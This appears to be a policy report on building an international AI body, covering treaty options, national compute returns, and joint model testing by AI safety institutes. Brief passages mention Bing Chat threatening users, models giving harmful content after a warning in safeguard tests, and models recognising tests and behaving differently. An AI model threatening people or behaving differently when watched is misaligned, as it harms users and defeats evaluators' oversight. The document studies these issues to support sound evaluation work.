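These are mostly measures for national governments, which can compel developers to comply in a way that an international body without a treaty cannot. Casper and colleagues give reasons to doubt that companies will volunteer enough information. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. When Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. An early international body would therefore need some of its members to pass disclosure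 laws at home, or it would receive mainly what companies were willing to publish.

### Starting with a treaty

Some researchers think AI is moving too fast for a long preparatory stage. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 for international AI agreements, and they recommend a conditional treaty. Governments would set a threshold of training compute, and national AI institutes would test any model above it at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause work. Auditors would examine developers' security and risk management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and inspectors would track chips and visit data centres. To be effective, the treaty would have to include the United States and China.

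The speed of AI development is a good reason for urgency, but technical gaps remain. Among the proposals in the review, the lowest compute threshold is 10²¹ operations and the highest starting threshold is 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. This range suggests that researchers do not yet know how much compute makes a model dangerous. The decision to pause would also depend heavily on test results, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

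Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They also accept that a treaty may require a change in how politicians and the public see the risk, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. In the meantime, they propose that governments introduce security audits, reporting by cloud companies and incident reporting. Supporters of a panel want similar early steps but, unlike them, Scholefield and colleagues say which treaty the steps should lead to.

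The history of climate agreements is a better argument for a treaty than speed is. Countries exchange comparable emissions inventories because the UNFCCC obliged them to, even though it set no binding limit on any country's emissions. Villalobos and Maas, whose work appears in the review, recommend a similar framework convention for AI. Governments would accept broad duties first and add detailed protocols later. The convention would list the possible protocols in advance and set a timetable for negotiating them, to keep the process from losing direction.

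A treaty that only required reporting might therefore be the best way to get evidence. It would still need to define what states must report, but governments could work out those definitions through voluntary reporting during the negotiations. The case for gathering evidence before adopting a treaty is much stronger if the treaty would set limits than if it would only require reporting.

### Starting with a nuclear-style agency

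Another proposal is to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a similar body for AI in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most discussions of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. And no event has yet persuaded governments of the danger of AI as the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded them of the danger of nuclear weapons.

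Some researchers answer that chips could serve the role uranium does in nuclear inspections, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The comparison is only partly right, because chips give off no radiation and so would be harder for inspectors to detect. Also, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy it without repeating the training.

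Nuclear history also shows that shared evidence does not guarantee agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN. It would have given an international organisation control over nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Both superpowers knew what an atomic bomb could do, but they failed to agree because they had no deal that both considered fair. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Boudreaux, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

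The history of nuclear governance still supports building technical institutions early. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which expanded the agency's mandate. When governments agreed to more inspections, they already had an organisation to carry them out.

Verification for AI may need similarly long preparation. Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks verification could become manageable if countries concentrate on chips and develop the methods and precedents ahead of time. That is a good reason to begin the research now, but inspections can wait because states have not yet accepted any obligations for inspectors to check.

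### Building no panel at all

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns for less regulation, opposes creating an international AI panel at all. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published after the Bletchley summit, repeats three criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. CEI also feared that an AI panel could end up approving models before release. At the summit, eight companies had agreed to test their most advanced models under government supervision before releasing them.

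The concern about conformity is serious, perhaps more so for AI than for the climate, because AI experts disagree about basic questions and have less research to settle them with. A text that everyone can sign may therefore obscure the most useful information. Assessors can reduce this problem by reporting their disagreements openly. Pouget and Dennis recommend several complementary reports with different contributors, and two already exist for AI, one from the UN AI Panel and one from Bengio's group.

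Fear of regulation is a less convincing objection to a panel. Governments and companies reached the testing agreement at Bletchley directly, without a panel. Three years later, neither the UN AI Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has the power to approve or block a model, and the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

CEI is right that evidence can lead to regulation. Casper and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers to act, which is the purpose of gathering it. That answer will satisfy only people who trust the information, so a panel that overstated its consensus would weaken this defence.

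### A test for what comes first

People who disagree about treaties and agencies often want similar first steps. A function should come early if governments would find it useful even without a treaty, if any later treaty would need it, and if states that distrust each other could accept it. The first condition matters because negotiations may stall for decades, as they did over binding limits on emissions. The second excludes work that occupies officials without contributing to a later treaty. The failure of the Baruch Plan is the best reason for the third.

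The test identifies what governments can start now, which may not be what matters most. Verification could matter more than anything else, but it fails the test because few states would admit inspectors without an agreement to enforce. Negotiation is how governments would reach a treaty, so the test does not apply to it, and five candidates remain.

| Function | Useful without a treaty? | Needed by any later treaty? | Acceptable to rivals? |
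|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Yes; governments could see how fast AI is growing, and where | Yes; a limit requires an agreed count | National totals, probably; the locations of chips, no |
| Test | Yes; governments could compare models | Yes, if obligations depend on what a model can do | Shared methods, yes; detailed results on weapons, no |
| Share | Yes; a warning lets others protect themselves | Yes; members would need to know when safeguards had failed | Warnings about common faults, often; a state's own failures, reluctantly |
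| Assess | Yes; governments need to know what the research supports | Yes; negotiators need a common account of the risks | Mostly, though the United States voted against appointing the UN AI Panel's members |
| Support participation | Yes; poorer countries could collect data and judge AI systems for themselves | Yes for a worldwide treaty; less so for one between a few AI powers | Training and travel money, yes; access to the most capable models, no |

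All five pass in some form, but most pass only in part. Testing passes where a state would reveal little. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Two rival institutes could agree on how to record a model's settings and score its answers without much trust, but they could not safely exchange a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen.

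Gathering evidence raises a similar problem. A country's total compute reveals something about its strength, but outsiders already estimate such totals from chip sales and data centres. A list of sites, however, would help an enemy choose targets. A new body could ask for totals first and leave the list to a later agreement that includes inspections.

Sharing warnings is easiest when the same fault threatens everyone. If a flaw in a widely used model lets criminals take control of it, Chinese and American users both benefit from a quick warning. A government has much less reason to admit that one of its laboratories lost control of a system, and without a treaty nobody can force it to.

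Support for poorer countries passes the test as long as it means training, equipment and money for staff. But Ho and colleagues warn that giving them the most capable models could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and that a body distributing these models might have to exclude some states or require members to accept rules. Deciding which states to exclude would bring back the disputes that an early body is meant to avoid.

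## Gathering comparable facts about AI development and use

A body that tried to count the world's frontier models today would have to piece the number together from company websites, legal filings and estimates by private researchers, although developers already have most of the information. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a wide information gap. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that after the breach at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

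The body would need the same few facts from every country, defined in the same way, rather than everything developers know. Laws in Europe and the United States already require developers to hand over some of these facts.

### What developers must already disclose

The EU asks developers for the most information. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. Developers must also document, and provide on request, the compute they used, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan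 (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Little of this becomes public. The Act treats the documentation as confidential, though it requires the Commission to publish a list of the most advanced models while protecting trade secrets (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*). But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

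The United States has no comparable federal law, so the duties come from individual states. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a developer releases one, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks of models they use internally. The law uses compute to decide who must report, but it does not require the reports to include compute, location or energy.

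From January 2027, New York will require large developers to file statements naming their main owners, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers that fail to file, or to correct false information, can be penalized $1,000 a day. Illinois will require similar statements from the same date and independent audits from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other American AI law requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026).

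The table compares these duties with what an international body would want to collect.

| What to collect | Who holds it | What these laws require | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains frontier models | Developers; the cloud companies that rent them chips | EU: notice above 10²⁵ operations. New York and Illinois: statements from January 2027 | Private databases; soon New York's list | Developers that stay out of these markets |
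| Compute used in training | Developers; cloud companies | EU: documentation on request | Researchers' estimates; a few developers' papers | Figures calculated by one method |
| Chips installed, and where | Chip makers; data-centre operators; customs offices | Nothing | Estimates from imports, satellite images and building permits | A full count, and who uses the chips |
| Releases and access terms | Developers | California: release date, intended uses, restrictions | Developers' release reports | Versions on offer in each country; models kept in-house |
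| Safeguards | Developers | California: a risk framework and summaries of assessments | The same documents, with redactions | The evidence behind the summaries |
| Use by sector and country | Developers; companies that resell models; statistical offices | Nothing | Surveys; figures that developers volunteer | A common standard; the use of downloaded models |
| Energy | Data-centre operators; utilities | EU: a model's energy consumption, on request | Estimates of each site's power capacity | Metered use, split between training and running models |
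| Water | Data-centre operators; utilities | Nothing | Some company totals | AI's share of each site's use |

Data on AI use are among the weakest. Developers can see how people use models running on the developers' own servers, but the UN AI Panel notes that they have no common standard for analysing those records while protecting privacy. Once people download a model and run it themselves, its developer may see nothing. EU energy-efficiency rules require large data centres to report how much water each site consumes, but the rules do not separate AI from other computing.

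### Why AI has no carbon dioxide equivalent

Methane and carbon dioxide can be measured in a common unit because both warm the atmosphere. The harms of AI have no such common effect. A forged video, a lost job and a stolen password injure different people in different ways, so weighting them would mostly be a moral judgement. The harm a model does also depends on who uses it, while a tonne of methane has the same warming effect whoever releases it. A model that helps a biology student could also help someone who wants to make a weapon.

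Compute is the closest candidate for a common measure. Erben and colleagues favour it because more training compute has generally produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate the amount before training begins. Outsiders can check it without learning many trade secrets. Training that uses more compute also costs more, so rules based on compute apply mainly to companies with the money to comply.

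Researchers can add up different kinds of computer chips by converting them into a common unit, the number of H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) that would provide the same computing power. The total is still only a measure of activity, like tonnes of fuel.

### Estimating training compute in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So:

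training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

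The second estimate is based on the developer's hardware. The developer has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues estimate that they usually run at 20% to 60% of their theoretical maximum, and this developer achieves 40%.

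training compute = chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The first estimate is about 16% higher than the second. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. A gap of this size is therefore no reason for suspicion.

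Suppose the developer wants to avoid the EU's rules for the most advanced models and reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. It would have to claim that it trained the model on 1.5 trillion tokens. The hardware estimate would then be about 17 times the reported figure, and Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. To make the two figures agree, the developer would also have to claim that it used the chips for only about five days.

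Electricity records could expose a developer that falsely reported a 90-day training run as lasting five days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 90-day run uses about 150 gigawatt-hours, while a five-day run would use about 8. The data centre operator would also have billed the developer for 90 days.

A smaller lie is harder to catch. The developer could report 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies 16.5 trillion tokens, to stay below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The hardware estimate would be only 1.6 times the reported figure, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so an inspector would need the cloud company's records to determine whether the report was false.

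A few companies hold most of those records. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of these companies also develop frontier models, so they hold the records needed to examine their own work. A developer that rents chips can divide its work among several cloud companies so that none has a complete record. And since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, the EU often needs another government's help to get the records. An international body could arrange that help under common rules.

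### What training compute leaves out

Even an accurate figure for a country's total compute can be misleading. Developers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same results with less compute, so the total could stay flat while the country's models became much more capable. Erben and colleagues cite models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of this trend.

Developers also train models on the output of other models. If a developer trains a small model on answers from the trillion-parameter model above, using 10²⁴ operations, the small model's own compute is less than 1% of the large one's, though it may have acquired many of the same abilities. The EU therefore counts the original model's compute too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works when one company owns both models,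 but a developer that bought the answers from a rival usually cannot find out how much compute the rival used.

Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10²⁵ operations to train, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend using the figure for the largest component, a rule that is partly a convention, like the 100-year horizon for methane. They accept that developers could exploit it by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

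Training compute also excludes the compute used when a model runs. The trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁵. If the model first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. To track this, a body would have to count the chips in use as well as training compute, and it would need test results to learn what the models could do.

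### A national return

The form below would fit on one page. Marenia, an invented country, has filled it in for 2027. Each entry includes a note on how sure the officials are of it. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* also records a level of certainty for each cluster of chips in its data.

| Line | Entry | Basis and certainty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers that trained a model above 10²⁵ operations | Company A and Company B | Legal notices; high | Names |
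| 2. Models above that threshold | Three: two released, one in-house only | Legal notices; medium, because an undeclared model is possible | The number |
| 3. Training compute of the largest model | 1.8 × 10²⁶ from the model; 1.6 × 10²⁶ from the hardware | Company A and cloud records; within 30% | A range, 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 4. Place of training | Two models in Marenia, one in neighbouring Ostland | Cloud records; high | Countries |
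| 5. AI chips running in Marenia on 31 December | Equivalent to 120,000 H100s; foreign companies own 70,000 | Operators and customs records; within 15% | National total |
| 6. Chips not yet running | 40,000 under installation; 200,000 announced | Operators; low for announced chips | National totals |
| 7. Access terms | One model through a paid service, one free to download | Release reports; high | Everything |
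| 8. Safeguards | Both developers publish a risk framework; an outsider has audited one | Company filings; medium | Everything |
| 9. Use | 24% of businesses: 52% in finance, 6% in farming | National survey; within 2 points | Everything |
| 10. Electricity for AI data centres | 1.2 terawatt-hours | Meters; within 5% | National total |
| 11. Water for AI data centres | 2.1 million cubic metres | Meters at six of nine sites, estimates for three; low | National total |

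The form counts models in the country where the developer has its headquarters, and chips, electricity and water in the country where the data centres are. Company B has its headquarters in Marenia but trained its model in Ostland, so the model appears in Marenia's return and the chips in Ostland's. Anyone calculating a world total would add up the models and the chips separately.

When a model has developers in more than one country, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* divides the model's compute equally among those countries. An equal split is arbitrary, but it keeps the world total correct by counting the compute only once.

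The lines can also be checked against one another. If 120,000 H100s ran at full power all year, at 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours, so an entry of 1.2 is plausible. An entry of 5 would suggest that officials had missed some chips. However, a large number of chips would not mean that Marenia trains many frontier models. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

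### Who reports, and who may see it

Reporting should be compulsory for companies, even if governments join the scheme voluntarily. California's legislators passed their law partly because some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient. People who are generally wary of regulation also support the idea. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Under the Californian approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public authorities check the claims.

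Most of the data would have to come through governments, which can compel companies to answer and check their figures against customs and electricity records. But a government may want to protect a leading domestic company or understate its strength in AI, and the UN AI Panel finds that even most rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

The United States would have particular trouble completing a return because its states receive the filings. California's law says where officials may send incident reports, and it names only state and federal recipients. The state laws also may not last, since a draft bill in Congress would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

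The body could reduce its dependence on governments by also taking documents directly from companies. Developers already publish release reports and risk frameworks to comply with Californian law, and sending the body a copy would take them almost no effort. Each government would still sign its national return, which the body could compare with the companies' documents. If a company had announced a model that its government left out, the body could ask the government about the omission.

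Confidentiality is harder to manage for AI data than for emissions data. The UNFCCC secretariat can merge a confidential figure into a national total, but this gives little protection when a country has only two developers. Company A could subtract its own compute from Marenia's total and learn Company B's. Publishing a range, as in line 3, avoids this and still shows how large the models are.

Too much secrecy would also leave more mistakes undetected, because outsiders often find them. Epoch AI tracks the power capacity of many data centres through satellite images and building permits, so its researchers could check a published national total.

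### How the return could go wrong

The most serious gap would be an undeclared large training run. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone. If Marenia had imported 200,000 chips and reported 120,000, the body could ask what had happened to the rest. An employee might also report a hidden project if the law protected whistleblowers. The outside data are also incomplete. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* found confirmed locations and performance for only 482 of the 786 clusters in Epoch AI's database, so a mismatch would justify questions but would not prove concealment.

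If a company rents 30,000 chips in another country, both countries might report them, which would inflate the totals. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this double counting by listing chips only under the company that operates them, not under its tenants. It also separates working chips from those that companies are installing or have only announced. The body could adopt both rules and then compare the world total with manufacturers' sales. If countries reported more chips than manufacturers had ever sold, some would have been counted twice.

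Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose eight developers report models between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10 × 10²⁵ operations, and none reports a model slightly larger. The reports could be honest, since a company may train a smaller model to avoid paperwork, but inspectors could use the cluster to decide where to request cloud records. The cluster is visible because Marenia's form starts at 10²⁵, well below the level at which the American state laws apply, whereas a form starting at 10²⁶ would omit all eight models.

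A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it regularly. The body would have to publish the old count alongside the new one for a few years so that readers don't mistake a higher threshold for a fall in the number of models.

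Old data may be the most common problem. Britain published its final emissions figures for 2024 in February 2026, and that delay does little harm because emissions change slowly. But the computing power of private AI clusters has grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. At that rate, a year-old total is 37% of the current one. Marenia could update its figures for models and chips every quarter and report the rest in its annual return. Each entry should include the date of its data, so that an official who copied last year's number of chips into a new form would also have to give last year's date.

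## Testing AI systems by common methods

Marenia's return shows that its developers trained three very large models, but not whether any of them could break into a hospital's computers or help a novice make a weapon. To find out, someone has to give the models tasks and count how many they complete. Other countries can use the count only if they know how the tester got it and could get much the same result themselves.

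Two testers can reach different verdicts on the same model. By the Chinese company DeepSeek's own figures, its model V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed like a model released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science benchmark, but the model did worse on tests that CAISI had kept private. On one of these, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

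CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. But outsiders cannot inspect a private test, and Chinese officials could dismiss its result more easily than the result of a test that institutes from several countries had designed and run together.

### Why testers get different scores

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school maths problems the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write, and that their software extracted its final answers differently. After they removed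 these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the teams' scores differed for another reason. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions they gave it. Evaluators call this elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score was closer to what a determined user could achieve, and the British one to what a casual user would get.

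NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the network of national institutes, treats grading and instructions separately. Evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria, but they may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to know its best performance, since wording that suits one model may confuse another. The guidance also warns that the same model can give materially different results on different cloud companies' services, for example because one company has compressed it.

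### What the joint exercises found

The institutes have published four joint exercises. The United States helped lead the pilot but does not appear among the participants in the later ones.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tests and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Britain, Singapore, United States | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and one test in 14 languages |
| Safeguards across languages, 2025 | Eight countries and the EU | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests of five kinds, in ten languages |
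| AI agents, 2025 | The same nine | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking; all unnamed | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |
| Data leaks in routine work, 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks |

For the exercise on safeguards, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. A third AI model graded the same answers and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the AI grader accepted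 because of the warning.

Translation can also change what a test measures. Canadian staff who graded the Cantonese answers noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

The exercise on agents was harder to interpret. The network presented it in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the two models behaved safely in an average of 46% and 23% of the fraud and leak tasks. In some tasks the models looked safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect safety to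 fall as the models' Farsi improves.

Some failures in the hacking challenges were the testers' fault. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of a model's ten attempts to fail. On one of the two benchmarks, 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's showed signs of faults such as missing files. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

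Singapore and South Korea then tested how well they could reproduce each other's results. They agreed on the tasks, the models, the AI grader and the criteria, but each built its own testing software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the six tasks Singapore had written, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of South Korea's. Nearly all of this gap was in correctness, since the model handled data safely in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of South Korea's. The software differed in several ways, including how the agent could ask the simulated user a question. A written plan was not enough to make the results match, which suggests that institutes also need to share code.

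### How many tasks a comparison needs

Scores also differ by chance. Suppose model A passes 40 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. To judge the gap, statisticians divide it by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce. Here 0.45 is the share of tasks passed by the two models together:

z = 0.10 ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × 2/100) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap counts as real when z is at least 1.96, which two equally capable models would reach only 5% of the time. Two such models would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in six, so an institute that announced that B was better would have only weak evidence.

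To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 40% and 50%, the institute would need about 385 tasks per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

The 0.84 in the formula corresponds to the 80% chance. With the 156 tasks per language in the exercise on agents, the same method could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

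The institute would have to write more than 385 tasks, because evaluators who adjust their instructions on the same tasks used for the final score will get an inflated score. NAAIMES suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point. If the institute reserved a quarter, it would need 1,540 tasks in total, although it could reserve a larger share of a big collection.

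Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for using more tasks. South Korea and Singapore each ran the model 60 times on Singapore's tasks, and the formula gives a z of about 2.6 for the gap between their results. But each country ran only six tasks, ten times each, and runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so the evidence for a gap is weaker than a z of 2.6 would normally indicate.

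Institutes can learn more from the same tests by comparing models task by task. Suppose model A passes 40 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50 of the same tasks. If only A passes 5 of them and only B passes 15, then z is (15 − 5) ÷ √20, or about 2.2, and the gap is probably real. If only A passes 20 and only B passes 30, z is about 1.4, which is weaker evidence of a gap. Institutes should therefore exchange their results for every task, because the totals are the same in both cases.

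### A joint evaluation, step by step

Suppose an international body wants to test a new model from Company A in Marenia, and three national institutes agree to do the work.

Testers begin by choosing a question specific enough to test, such as what share of a set of network attacks the model can complete without help, if each attack would take a skilled person a day. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague. They should also know who will use the answer. The French institute, whose advice AISI summarises, recommends asking at the start which results would change a decision.

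Next they write down the protocol before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit a favoured outcome. It covers the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the limits on time and text, and the rules for scoring. Singapore's AI safety institute drew a similar lesson from the exercise on safeguards, where even graders working in one language disagreed about borderline answers. A trial on an older model should expose mistakes like the wrong file name.

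The institutes then need access to the model, so they ask Company A for the version it plans to release and another without safeguards. With only the first, they could not easily tell whether the model was unable to carry out an attack or had refused to. They also need the company's agreement on what they may publish, preferably before testing starts.

All three institutes run the same code and keep complete records, including the model's version and settings and every transcript. One of them also builds its own version of the test to see whether the result depends on the shared software.

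When the institutes compare results, the model has passed 52%, 50% and 38% of 385 tasks. The third score is too low to be explained by chance, so the staff read the transcripts and find that the third institute's cloud provider was cutting off long answers. After a new run, the third score is 51%. If the institutes had averaged the original scores, they would have reported 47% and missed the fault.

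Finally, the institutes decide what to publish. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous material and anything that would spoil the test. In this case the institutes could publish the question, the method and the scores with their margins of error. They would share the tasks and the details of successful attacks only with people who need them.

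### What limits any testing programme

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many published benchmarks and their answers, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. Private tests reduce this problem, but an institute that tests a model on the developer's own servers sends its questions to the developer. NIST, the American standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that partly addresses this. According to ExecutiveGov, organisations supply test data that other participants cannot access, and developers submit their models. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, lists keeping the data out of training among the benefits. An international body could ask each national institute for a private set of tasks, so that no government would hold the whole test.

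Tests also become less useful as models improve. In CAISI's evaluation, four models scored between 93% and 96% on problems from a 2024 maths contest, so the contest hardly distinguished them. The same models ranged from 41% to 78% on the private software test. When most models score near the top of a test, evaluators have to replace it with a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

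CAISI keeps its series going with a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates both from the pattern of passes and failures:

chance of success = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. Models that took different but overlapping tests can then share one scale. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. The scale gives equal weight to five subjects, such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and countries would have to agree on how to weight them.

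A more serious limit is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic and report any signs of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without showing it. A poor result on a safety test is therefore better evidence of danger than a good result is of safety.

### Who can get access

Anyone can download and test an open model. The institutes used open models in the pilot and in the exercise on safeguards, and CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented chips. Evaluators mostly depend on the developer's consent to test closed models.

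Some governments have obtained access to AI models before release. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release, but they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The separate tests covered more ground, but where they differed, neither institute's result could confirm the other's. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test models before release.

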